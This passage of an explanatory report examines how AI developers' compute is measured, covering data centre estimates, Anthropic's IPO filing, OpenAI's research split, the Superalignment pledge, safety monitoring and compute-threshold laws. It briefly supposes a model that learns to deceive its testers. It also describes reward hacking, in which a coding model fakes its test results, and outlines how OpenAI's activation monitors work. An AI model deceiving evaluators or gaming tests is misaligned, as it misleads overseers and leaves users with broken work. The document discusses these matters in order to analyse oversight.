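Even so, the estimate for the whole campus nearly doubled in five days. Epoch AI raised it from 421 MW to 618 MW on 28 October 2026, which it labels a revision, and to 824 MW on 1 November, which it labels build-out progress. Each increase is equivalent to about two buildings. Anyone who plotted the figures without reading the labels would mistake the correction for construction.

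### How much of the world the public data cover

Epoch's dataset now includes 99 sites with a combined 15.7 GW of IT power. Epoch estimates that it covered 45% of the world's AI computing capacity on 6 November 2026, with a 90% range of 30% to 78%. When the dataset launched in late 2025, it included 13 American sites that made up about 15% of world capacity. An earlier dataset of about 500 systems, compiled by Pilz and colleagues for *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), covered an estimated 10% to 20% of global performance.

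The range is so wide partly because nobody knows the world's total AI computing capacity. Epoch compares the capacity it has found with its estimate of all AI chips sold by manufacturers, and errors in either number affect the result. Much of the missing capacity may be in data centres below 100 MW, which attract less news coverage and are harder to spot. Most of the sites in the dataset are American, and Epoch generally leaves out sites that opened before 2024.

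The growth rates are more reliable because they concern the largest sites, which are the hardest to miss. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months between 2019 and 2025. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and the record power capacity every ten months since mid-2024. At those rates, computing capacity grows by a factor of about 3.3 in a year and power capacity by about 2.3, because newer chips do more work per watt.

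### Who is using the chips, and for what

All the figures so far are for capacity. Epoch AI says these data centres typically use 60% to 80% of their capacity on average, and satellite images do not show what the power is used for. Musk has announced two additions to Colossus 2, a former police and fire training ground called Gun Range and a former warehouse for Spam tinned meat, called Spam. He says Gun Range will train models and Spam will run them. Both will use GB300 chips, so an analyst studying satellite images would have only his word for the difference. Heat and electricity readings would not settle the question on their own either. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that power monitoring alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation.

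The user is just as hard to identify. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to take all the capacity of Colossus 1, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026). A change of tenant can't be seen from above, and outsiders know about this one because of the agreement. Records of users can also mislead. Epoch AI's table of record-holding data centres lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1 in September 2024, some 20 months before Anthropic signed, evidently because the entry describes the present tenant.

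Epoch's main page lists Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Cursor, a coding-software company that SpaceX has bought, as users of Colossus 2, while Epoch AI's *Satellite explorer* lists only Anthropic. Heffernan adds Reflection AI, another developer, which began renting chips there in July. Khaleej Times' *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (2026) reports that Google is also a SpaceX customer. A regulator who credited all of Colossus 2 to its owner would overstate SpaceX's computing power and understate its competitors'. To divide it correctly, the regulator would need the rental contracts, which are private except where a company has had to describe them to investors.

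## What Anthropic's IPO filing shows about its use of compute

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, became one of those companies in autumn 2026. It published its S-1 on 26 October, ahead of its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. It amended the document on 2 November, and its shares began trading on 19 November. The S-1 gives the total cost of the compute the company used, a partial breakdown of that cost by purpose, and the terms of its largest contracts.

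### Who used $8.95 billion of compute

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) works out where the money went. Anthropic's accounts group expenses by function, and compute appears under three headings:

- *Cost of revenue* is what it costs to run Claude for paying customers.
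- *Research and development* covers training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude.
- *Sales and marketing* is mostly fees to the cloud companies that resell Claude, but apparently also includes the cost of letting people use it free.

The cost of revenue was $2.38 billion. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access cost at most $0.64 billion and gets the rest by subtraction:

8.95 − 2.38 − 0.64 = $5.93 billion

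This figure is the outlet's estimate of the compute used for training, research and internal purposes, and it does not appear in Anthropic's accounts. Tom's Hardware calls it a minimum because both subtracted amounts are probably too high. Cost of revenue may include non-compute costs such as customer support. The upper limit on free access seems to be the sales and marketing expense minus resellers' fees. For the first half of 2025, Tom's Hardware puts that limit at $119 million, while Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) gives the whole sales, marketing and partnership expense as $120 million. Some of that money surely paid for salaries and advertising rather than free access.

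| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16bn | $16.29bn |
| Compute and infrastructure | $2.33bn | $8.95bn |
| Serving customers | $1.02bn | $2.38bn |
| Free access, at most (estimate) | $0.12bn | $0.64bn |
| Training, research and internal use, at least (estimate) | $1.20bn | $5.93bn |
| The same as a share of compute | about 51% | 66% |

In one year, Anthropic's revenue rose 14-fold and its cost of serving customers rose 2.3-fold. Spending on training, research and internal use rose about fivefold, going from about half of the combined cost to two thirds. That share grew partly because Anthropic didn't have enough chips. It told investors that customers wanted more compute than it had, so it would presumably have spent more on serving them if it could.

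Calling the $5.93 billion a minimum also assumes that Anthropic divided its costs fairly between customers and research. A company about to sell shares has a reason to keep its reported cost of revenue low, because investors look closely at how much of each dollar of revenue is left after the cost of serving customers (85 cents in Anthropic's case). If Anthropic had booked some customer-related compute as research, the $5.93 billion would be too high. There is no evidence that it did, but Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic does not disclose how it decides the split, so readers cannot check.

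The total looks more solid and is fairly close to an outside estimate. Before the S-1 came out, Epoch AI used press reports to estimate that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. These add up to $6.8 billion, 7% below the $7.33 billion that Anthropic reported for the year.

### How much computing the money bought

Anthropic's compute costs grew even faster from July to September. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) uses the amended S-1 to put them at $18.81 billion for the first nine months of the year. Subtracting the first-half cost leaves $9.86 billion for the third quarter, more than in the previous six months combined.

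Anthropic's use of compute did not necessarily double with its bill. The company said it had bought $5 billion of capacity on short-term contracts, which cost much more per unit than its multi-year agreements. If all of that spending came in the third quarter, as the explanation for the quarter's operating loss implies, it made up half the bill. Revenue per dollar spent on compute fell from $2.08 in the second quarter to about $1.72 in the third.

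An auditor would therefore want figures for chips or megawatts as well as dollars. Tom's Hardware reports that the S-1 gives no gigawatt figures and no percentages for the four families of chips Anthropic uses: Amazon's Trainium, Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), which describes a confidential draft, mentions 3.5 gigawatts of dedicated capacity under the long-term contracts, though most of it may not be running yet.

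A very rough conversion is possible using Epoch AI's estimate that Anthropic used 1.19 million H100-equivalents in December 2025:

1. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that the nine-month cost rose by $14.4 billion in a year, so it was about $4.4 billion in the first nine months of 2025.
2. Subtracting that from the $7.33 billion for the full year leaves about $2.9 billion for October to December.
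3. That quarter had 2,208 hours, so 1.19 million H100-equivalents would supply about 2.6 billion chip-hours.
4. Dividing the cost by the hours gives about $1.10 per H100-equivalent per hour.

Epoch AI's 90% range for the number of chips implies a price between about $0.77 and $1.58. The true price is probably above $1.10, because Anthropic had fewer chips in October than in December.

At $1.10 an hour and 35% utilisation, $5.93 billion buys about 6.7 × 10²⁷ operations. That is 25 times the output of 100,000 H100 chips running for 90 days. It would be enough for several very large training runs with plenty left over for experiments, but the accounts don't show whether Anthropic used it that way.

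### Adding up the contracts

Anthropic has yet to spend most of the money described in its S-1. Its minimum purchase commitments, which exclude equipment leases, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to about $265.6 billion in mid-2026. Tom's Hardware counts about $245 billion more in minimum commitments signed since then, but that figure includes leases.

In October the S-1 still had a blank where the total should have been, so journalists added up the contracts themselves. Tom's Hardware got $782 billion to $807 billion. Sorting its list by the kind of promise involved shows what went into that sum:

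| Kind of figure | Contracts | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum, owed whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity | Google $114.5bn, Amazon $110bn, Microsoft $44.9bn | $269.4bn |
| Rent for equipment, before interest | Broadcom $161.2bn | $161.2bn |
| Approximate contract value, part of it conditional | Lambda $41.3bn | $41.3bn |
| Maximum | SpaceXAI $120.5bn, Nscale $44.6bn | $165.1bn |
| Estimate, no fixed commitment | More TPU capacity $125–150bn, AMD $20bn or more | $145–170bn |
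| Sum | | $782–807bn |

(Lambda and Nscale are specialist cloud companies.) The arithmetic is correct, but the sum mixes minimums, maximums and estimates, so it is neither the least Anthropic must pay nor the most it could pay. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) makes the same objection to an $807 billion figure from MarketWatch. It also warns against comparing that figure with the $518 billion Reuters had taken from the confidential draft, about 80% of which Anthropic could not cancel or had to pay regardless of use. The contracts also changed between the two documents. Microsoft's minimum, for instance, rose from $31.4 billion in the draft to $44.9 billion in the public document.

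Anthropic has agreed to pay Amazon at least $110 billion between May 2026 and April 2036. It owes the money even if it leaves the machines idle, and it can get out only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach.

The SpaceXAI deal is far less binding, though its maximum value is larger, at $120.5 billion into 2029. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) quotes the terms. Anthropic pays about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. The initial periods end in January and March 2027, and after that either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. If Anthropic gave notice as soon as it could, it would pay the full rate for at most about seven months. That comes to about $22 billion, and adding the fees from the months when capacity was still arriving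 would leave the total well short of $120.5 billion. SpaceXAI can also cancel, so the contract does not guarantee Anthropic the compute.

The difference also affects forecasts of Anthropic's costs. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest contracts with stated amounts will cost about $103 billion a year on average once the capacity is available. The SpaceXAI contract accounts for about $37 billion of that, more than a third, and is the easiest of the five to cancel.

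### The official total

Anthropic added the total of its contractual obligations to its IPO filing on 2 November. According to The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026), the table of obligations had been empty in the first confidential draft, five confidential amendments and the October document. The total was $895.4 billion, "substantially all" of it for compute and infrastructure. About $69.8 billion is due within twelve months of the end of September, and $447.5 billion before the end of 2030. The remaining half is due by 2045.

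Anthropic's total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated payments, because the contracts behind them set no fixed amount. These payments are probably much the same as the last kind of item in the table above. Without that kind, the contracts that Tom's Hardware could identify come to $637 billion, some $258 billion less than Anthropic's total. With it included, the press figure had seemed to be off by only about 10%.

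Leases probably account for most of the difference. Hindustan Times reports that, at the end of June, Anthropic had signed $321 billion of leases that had not yet begun, about twice the Broadcom rent in the table. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes Anthropic Direct, a programme in which partners find the land and power, run the data centres and lease the compute to Anthropic. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years, though part of it may overlap with the Broadcom leases.

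Some of these chips will belong to companies that exist only to own them. According to Hindustan Times, a new company borrows money, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic, while Broadcom promises to support the debt. The first such deal raised $35 billion, and Broadcom announced another of $63 billion on the day the S-1 came out. A search limited to chips owned by AI developers or large cloud companies could miss the chips held this way.

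### What the accounts leave out

Anthropic manages its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". This makes commercial sense because chips that serve customers during the day can run experiments at night. But it makes auditing harder, because no building or contract is tied to a particular use.

The accounts do not separate the uses either. Anthropic's $5.93 billion or more covers at least four activities that a safety auditor would want to tell apart:

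- experiments
- the final training runs that produce released models
- safety research
- the company's own use of Claude, including for writing code and doing research

Final training runs may well account for only a small part of Anthropic's research compute. Epoch AI found that they used less than half of research compute at the three other developers it studied. But Anthropic's accounts don't show whether the company spent 10% or 60% of its research compute on final training runs, or whether it trained one large model or five during the half-year.

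According to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, Anthropic also did not disclose in its confidential draft what it spends on safety research, though it told investors that this research competes with model development for compute. Anthropic had published some figures elsewhere. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, about 6% of its AI research compute went to safety in a sample week in July. The share was 12% for research carried out by AI itself.

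If 6% had applied to the whole $5.93 billion, safety research would have used about $360 million of compute in the first half of 2026. This estimate is unreliable because the 6% comes from a week outside that half-year, and the $5.93 billion includes internal use that may not count as research. The 6% also depends on how work is classified. When work advanced safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work, which it calls conservative. A company that counted such work as safety research would report a higher percentage for the same use of compute.

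People with access to internal records can learn much more. Anthropic has shown unreleased benchmark scores and other internal data to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and has pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company. But in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), one of Anthropic's co-founders acknowledged that redacting a lot of METR's report had made METR's work harder to check.

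### Which figures an accountant has audited

American securities rules require a company going public to include audited accounts for its most recent full years, so an outside accountant had to audit Anthropic's accounts for 2025, the year of the $7.33 billion figure. The $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026 and the $9.86 billion for the third quarter are interim figures, which are usually not audited. Accountants often *review* such figures instead, which means questioning management and looking for anything odd without testing the underlying records. Both figures should be fully audited as part of the 2026 accounts, which Anthropic will publish in 2027.

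The November amendment updated the interim accounts from June to September, but they remained unaudited. Under a rule that the National Law Review cites, the June accounts would have become too old to use on 13 November, so Anthropic needed September figures to list when it did. Some critics had suspected it of hiding a bad quarter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought it more likely that 26 days was too little time to prepare full quarterly accounts to the required standard, and the figures did appear a week later.

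The amendment still left blanks, including the price range, the number of shares on offer and a measure of October revenue. Anthropic set the price range on 10 November and sold the shares at $83 on 18 November, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). None of the blanks that remained on 2 November concerned the use of compute, because the S-1 had never included a line for final training runs or safety research.

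### What an accountant's opinion certifies

An auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's financial statements are fairly presented, in all material respects, under the accounting rules. "Material" means large enough to matter to an investor. To check Anthropic's compute costs, an auditor might compare invoices from Google and Amazon with the contracts and payments, and confirm that Anthropic recorded each cost in the right period. The auditor would also look at how the company divides shared costs between customers and research, since a mistake would distort its profit margin.

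The filing is evidence of Anthropic's compute use because the bills come from other companies that keep their own books. Anthropic could not easily invent or conceal billions of dollars of rented capacity. Some of those companies also invest in Anthropic, which makes them less independent than ordinary suppliers, but their accounts are still audited.

Even as financial evidence, the opinion covers only the financial statements and their notes, not the rest of the S-1, where companies put their commentary, their chosen performance measures and most of their forecasts. The accountant also doesn't have to give a separate opinion on internal financial controls until the company's second annual report after listing.

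Anthropic's accounts could be wrong by the cost of a large training run and still be fairly stated, because auditors tolerate errors that are too small to be material. A common rule of thumb sets the limit at 0.5% to 1% of revenue, which would be $23 million to $46 million on Anthropic's 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion. At $1.10 per H100-equivalent per hour, $23 million buys about 21 million chip-hours, or 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations at 35% utilisation. That is more than twice the training compute above which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

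Anthropic's accounts could be accurate even if a training run was unsafe. Suppose Anthropic trained a model that learned to deceive its testers, paid Amazon for the chips and correctly recorded the payment as research and development. The accountant would have no reason to object. Accounting rules don't cover what data went into the model, which dangerous abilities it acquired or who could access its weights, and accountants aren't trained to judge those things. A lawsuit or large loss caused by the model could later affect the accounts, but by then the training run would be long over.

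## How OpenAI divides its compute between research, training and users

OpenAI has published no accounts like Anthropic's. It filed for an IPO confidentially, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said the sale would not come this year, Tom's Hardware reports. Outsiders have to rely on leaked investor documents, a few figures that OpenAI released and one executive's testimony in court. From this material, Epoch AI estimates that about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to the final training runs of the models it released. Anthropic's S-1 does not give the equivalent figure.

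### Reconstructing 2024

To estimate OpenAI's total compute spending in 2024, Epoch AI started with figures reported by The Information and the *New York Times*: $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research, "amortized" over multiple years. Amortising spreads a cost over several years' accounts, so the $1 billion was one year's share of a larger bill. The reports did not give the number of years. Epoch assumed two, which makes the research bill $2 billion and brings research and development compute to $5 billion. It combined training and research because nobody outside OpenAI knows where the company draws the line between them.

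Epoch then estimated what the final training runs cost. It looked at models that OpenAI released or announced from about April 2024 to March 2025, a quarter later than the spending, since a company pays for training some months before a release. For GPT-4.5, the most expensive of these models, Epoch knew more about the hardware than about the number of operations. It therefore used the simplest possible formula:

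cost = chips × hours × price per chip-hour

Its ranges were 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, 90 to 165 days, and $1.50 to $3 an hour. The number of chips came partly from satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona. Values near the middle of each range give

65,000 × (120 × 24) × $2 ≈ $374 million.

The cost would be $130 million if all three inputs were at the low end and $1.19 billion if all three were at the high end.

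For the other models Epoch estimated the number of operations and converted them to dollars:

cost = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

There are 3,600 seconds in an hour, so the part in brackets is the number of operations one chip performs in an hour. Take GPT-4o, a smaller model from 2024, for which Epoch's range is 1 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ operations. At 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations and 35% utilisation, the steps are:

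1. One H100 performs (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.35 × 3,600 ≈ 1.25 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour.
2. The run needs (2.5 × 10²⁵) ÷ (1.25 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 20 million chip-hours.
3. At $2 an hour, that costs about $40 million.

GPT-4o's final training run probably cost around a tenth as much as GPT-4.5's. Some of Epoch's other inputs are much less precise. Its range for Sora Turbo, a video generator, is 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ operations, a factor of 100.

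Together the final runs cost about $480 million, which was 9.6% of the $5 billion and about 7% of all OpenAI's compute spending, including inference. Roughly a quarter of that total went on inference, and the remaining two thirds, about $4.5 billion, went on other research and development. This covers experiments, basic research, the training of models that OpenAI never released, and *synthetic data*, which is training material that a model writes for another model. An unreleased model can be as capable as a released one, so a safety auditor shouldn't assume that the $4.5 billion went only on small tests.

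The press figures are the weakest part of the estimate because they came from documents OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, when the last quarter of the year was still a forecast. The guess about amortisation also affects the result. If OpenAI spread its research bill over four years, research and development compute was $7 billion and final runs took about 7% of it. If the $1 billion was the whole bill, final runs took 12%. But it is hard to adjust the inputs enough to make final runs the largest item. Even with every input at the high end, GPT-4.5 would have used less than a quarter of the $5 billion.

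### MiniMax and Z.ai

OpenAI's division of compute in a single year might be unusual. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending on research and development compute in the IPO documents for their January 2026 Hong Kong listings. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), written for Epoch, uses those figures to repeat the analysis for both companies. They publish most of their models, which also makes the number of computing operations easier to estimate.

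| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5bn | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141m | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216m | 12.3% |

The totals for MiniMax and Z.ai are better evidence than OpenAI's because they come from IPO documents rather than leaks, but the shares are still estimates. Denain and Wu assumed a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour and utilisation of 15% to 35% for pre-training, then ran the calculation 50,000 times with values drawn from those ranges. Utilisation is lower in reinforcement learning because the model spends much of the time generating attempts. For that stage, they give a range of 5% to 20% in their main text but 1% to 10% in their appendix. The same number of operations costs about three times as much at the middle of the lower range as at the middle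 of the higher one.

MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on a family of video models called Hailuo. Denain and Wu estimate that training one of them, Hailuo 02, cost $18 million, with a 90% range of $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, close to the other two. That figure is too low because the total still includes the experiments behind Hailuo. Z.ai's share may be too high because its reported spending covers fees to outside suppliers of compute but leaves out any research done on its own machines.

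Denain and Wu also warn that they measured spending, not operations. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, because jobs fail and chips sit idle while researchers fix mistakes. Final runs therefore account for a larger share of operations than of spending. If OpenAI's final runs achieved 35% utilisation and the rest of its research and development averaged 15%, a 9.6% share of spending would be about 20% of operations. An auditor counting operations and an investor counting dollars could therefore both be correct while reporting shares that differ by a factor of two.

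Three companies are too few for the differences between their shares to explain much. A developer behind the leaders can copy what already works, so it should need fewer experiments and spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits that prediction, but Z.ai doesn't. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive, which seems fair because a single video model can change the result so much. At all three companies, final runs take a minority of the spending, even though their budgets differ by a factor of 35.

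### OpenAI's compute since 2024

OpenAI is the only leading developer to have disclosed its computing capacity over several years. It reported 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025, roughly tripling each year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew even faster, from 103,000 H100-equivalents to about 1.74 million in those two years, a 17-fold increase.

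To convert gigawatts into chips, Epoch assumes that the mix of chips in OpenAI's new capacity each year matched Nvidia's sales a few months earlier, which allows time for installation. Epoch gives 90% odds that OpenAI's gigawatt figures cover only IT power. If they also include cooling and other overheads, the estimate for the end of 2025 would drop to just over 1 million H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI also estimated OpenAI's compute from its reported cloud spending, dividing the $16.3 billion for 2025 by the going price of a chip-hour. This gave 1.64 million H100-equivalents, very close to the estimate from power. The two methods agreed less well for the end of 2024, giving 506,000 from spending and 384,000 from power. The close match for 2025 suggests that the conversion to H100-equivalents is sound, but it is weaker evidence that the inputs are accurate, because the power figures and probably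 the spending figures originated with OpenAI.

Epoch reports that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference in 2025. In 2024, R&D had taken almost three quarters. Half of the 2025 total of $16.3 billion is about $8 billion, so R&D spending rose by some 60% even as its share fell. The $8 billion estimate is broadly in line with an earlier projection of about $9 billion, which Epoch took from The Information's reporting.

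The even split excludes the compute Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models in its own products. OpenAI neither pays for nor controls those chips, which Epoch thinks could equal as much as a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. Adding that much capacity and counting it all as inference would lower the share for research and development from 50% to 40%. Anthropic pays for the compute when cloud companies resell Claude, so that compute appears in Anthropic's totals.

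Accounting figures can instead overstate spending on research compute. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*, relays a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI spent about $19 billion on research and development in 2025. That is more than its entire cloud bill. Research and development in a company's accounts usually includes salaries and share awards, so treating the $19 billion as research compute would overstate that spending by a factor of two or more.

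No similar estimate exists of what OpenAI's final runs cost in 2025, but their share may have fallen. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5's final run was smaller than GPT-4.5's. Until autumn 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute in pre-training as in later stages. OpenAI and others then found ways to train models to reason through problems, which made the later stages far more productive. In Epoch's hypothetical example, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on later stages could now get the same performance for $20 million and $2 million.

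Those methods needed a lot of testing, so the total compute behind GPT-5, including experiments, was probably larger than for GPT-4.5. A legal threshold based only on the compute used to train one model would include the smaller final run but not the growth in the other compute used to develop it. Epoch AI adds that it is unclear what to count even for the final run. If a large model writes the training data for a small one, it is debatable whether the small model's total should include the compute that trained the large one.

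For 2026, only OpenAI's expected total spending on compute is available, not how it will be divided. The company's president, Greg Brockman, testified in May that it expected to spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026, up from roughly $30 million in 2017, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says* (2026). He was testifying in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and false testimony carries penalties that a press release does not, but the figure was still a plan. If OpenAI spends the money and keeps 2025's even split, about $25 billion will go to research and development, five times the amount in 2024. Growth on that scale would fit the company's internal forecast, reported by Epoch AI, of "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027.

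### Five developers compared

Epoch has made the same kind of estimate of total compute for four of OpenAI's competitors. These are its figures for December 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use (median) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
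| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind is well within the margin of error. SpaceXAI's range is the narrowest, presumably because the company ran mostly on its own data centres, which outsiders had studied closely. Meta's is the widest relative to its estimate, because how it divides its chips internally is as hard to see as it is at Google. Epoch also has trouble defining what to count at both companies. For example, it excludes chips used to choose which advertisements to show, but it isn't sure how much of DeepMind's research serves Google's ordinary products.

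Epoch based its estimate for Anthropic mainly on a memo that OpenAI wrote for its own investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. A company raising money has a motive to understate a rival's capacity. Epoch widened the range to between 1.0 and 1.9 gigawatts to allow for error. It also checked the figure against an Amazon campus in Indiana, which it thinks held about 470,000 H100-equivalents for Anthropic at the time.

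Anthropic's 2025 compute bill, as given in its S-1, was about 45% of OpenAI's reported cloud spending, yet in the table Anthropic has 68% as much compute as OpenAI. Epoch lists three possible explanations and doesn't choose between them. Anthropic may have added most of its chips late in the year, the Amazon and Google chips it rents are cheaper than Nvidia's, and the two companies may count their costs differently.

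The table combines compute for research, training and inference, so a developer can rank high only because it has many users. OpenAI serves around a billion people. If half its compute went to them, it had about 870,000 H100-equivalents for research at the end of 2025. Google DeepMind would have more than that if it used 60% of its compute for research, but nobody outside Google knows whether it does.

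### The 20% pledge

Safety research is part of research and development, and none of these estimates gives a separate figure for it. But in July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work on controlling future AI systems more intelligent than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had "secured to date", over four years. The team's work was a branch of *alignment* research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as their developers intend.

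OpenAI disbanded the team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike ten months after promising it 20% of its compute. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining staff of about 25 to other work. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team who said it had never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI divided its compute in a budget that it revised every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra chips in between. According to Kahn's sources, senior managers routinely turned down the team's requests.

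A 2026 *New Yorker* investigation found that the team got only 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute, on its oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew.

Kahn's sources were anonymous, some because they feared losing shares in the company, so readers can't judge how much each of them could have known. But Leike wrote under his own name that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Altman and Brockman replied to Leike publicly, thanking him and saying that safety work had to keep pace with each new model. The evidence that the team got far less than a fifth of the compute is strong.

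Whether OpenAI broke its promise is harder to establish, because it never said how to calculate the 20%. One of Kahn's sources listed several readings:

- 20% in each of the four years
- 5% a year for four years
- 1% or 2% a year for three years, and the bulk in the fourth

The last of these matches the 1% to 2% that the *New Yorker* reported. On that reading, OpenAI could have claimed to be on schedule until it dissolved the team.

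The words "secured to date" weaken the pledge further by tying it to the compute OpenAI had in July 2023, not to whatever it would have later. By a rough calculation, the pledge came to about 21,000 H100-equivalents, which is 20% of the roughly 103,000 OpenAI had at the end of 2023. OpenAI could have kept its promise by permanently setting those chips aside for alignment research, but they would have made up only 5% of its fleet at the end of 2024 and just over 1% at the end of 2025. "Secured" may also have covered chips on order, which would raise these percentages.

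The reorganisation also made OpenAI's safety compute harder to measure. Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that OpenAI said it had folded the team's researchers into its wider research arm. There may be good reasons for safety researchers to work alongside the people who build the models. But an auditor can use the company's budget to count the chips assigned to a separate team. If safety work is spread across many teams, the auditor has to identify it one computing job at a time.

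### What counts as safety compute

Developers have published very little about safety's share of compute since then. Anthropic's figure of about 6% of research compute, from one sample week in July 2026, is the closest to a direct answer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) puts the compute used for its new safety monitoring at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored. This figure resembles the one in the old pledge but measures something different.

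The system uses small detectors to monitor a model's internal activity at every word fragment it produces. When they flag something suspicious, larger automated investigators examine what the model did and, where available, its written reasoning. The system covers reinforcement learning and tests in which the more capable models can use tools, and all tool use by Astra, OpenAI's most capable model at the time. The stated coverage does not include ordinary pre-training or most of the inference that serves ChatGPT's users.

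The 20% is therefore extra compute on part of OpenAI's work, and *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) describes it the same way. If the monitored work made up a tenth of the company's compute, monitoring would add 2% to the total, and if it made up half, 10%. OpenAI didn't say in its announcement which share is closer. Monitoring is also different from alignment research, because it can catch a model misbehaving but doesn't explain how to build one that behaves well.

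Still, the compute used for monitoring is comparatively easy to count. Monitoring runs as a separate process, so a company can compare how much compute a job uses with and without it. Most alignment work is harder to isolate because it happens during training. OpenAI says it is improving the scoring in reinforcement learning so that models can't earn high marks by exploiting flaws in the test, a behaviour known as *reward hacking*. A coding model that fakes its test results is unsafe, and it is also useless to a customer who wants working code. When OpenAI trains that behaviour away, the same operations on the same chips make the model both safer and more valuable, so no measurement of the hardware could divide them into a safety part and a capability part.

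A company has to choose a rule for counting work that serves both safety and capability, and that rule can affect the reported safety share more than the compute does. A developer might spend 5% of its research compute on work that only improves safety, 15% on work that serves both purposes equally, and 80% on capability alone. Anthropic's convention counts the mixed work as capability, so this developer would report 5%. It would report 20% if it counted the mixed work as safety, and 12.5% if it split that work evenly.

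An outside auditor could insist that every company use the same rule, but someone would still have to apply it to thousands of individual jobs, and the researchers who ran those jobs are the ones who know what they were for. Those researchers may disagree. One who improves a model's ability to follow complicated instructions might sincerely call the work alignment, while a colleague calls it product development.

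## Laws that make developers declare large training runs

Legislators have mostly regulated training runs by size, which avoids arguments about what a run was for. A *compute threshold* is a number of training operations above which legal duties apply. In October 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set one at 10²⁶ operations, and for about a year developers had to tell the American government about runs that large. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California, New York and the European Union now have their own thresholds, but only the EU requires developers to notify a regulator of each model that exceeds the threshold.

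### What Executive Order 14110 required

The order rested on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information from industry for national defence. Its text, in the Federal Register (2023), gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, very capable general-purpose models. They had to report:

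- training that was under way or planned, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they guarded them
- the results of *red-team tests*, in which testers try to get harmful behaviour out of a model, and what the company had done in response

Anyone who acquired, built or possessed a large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power.

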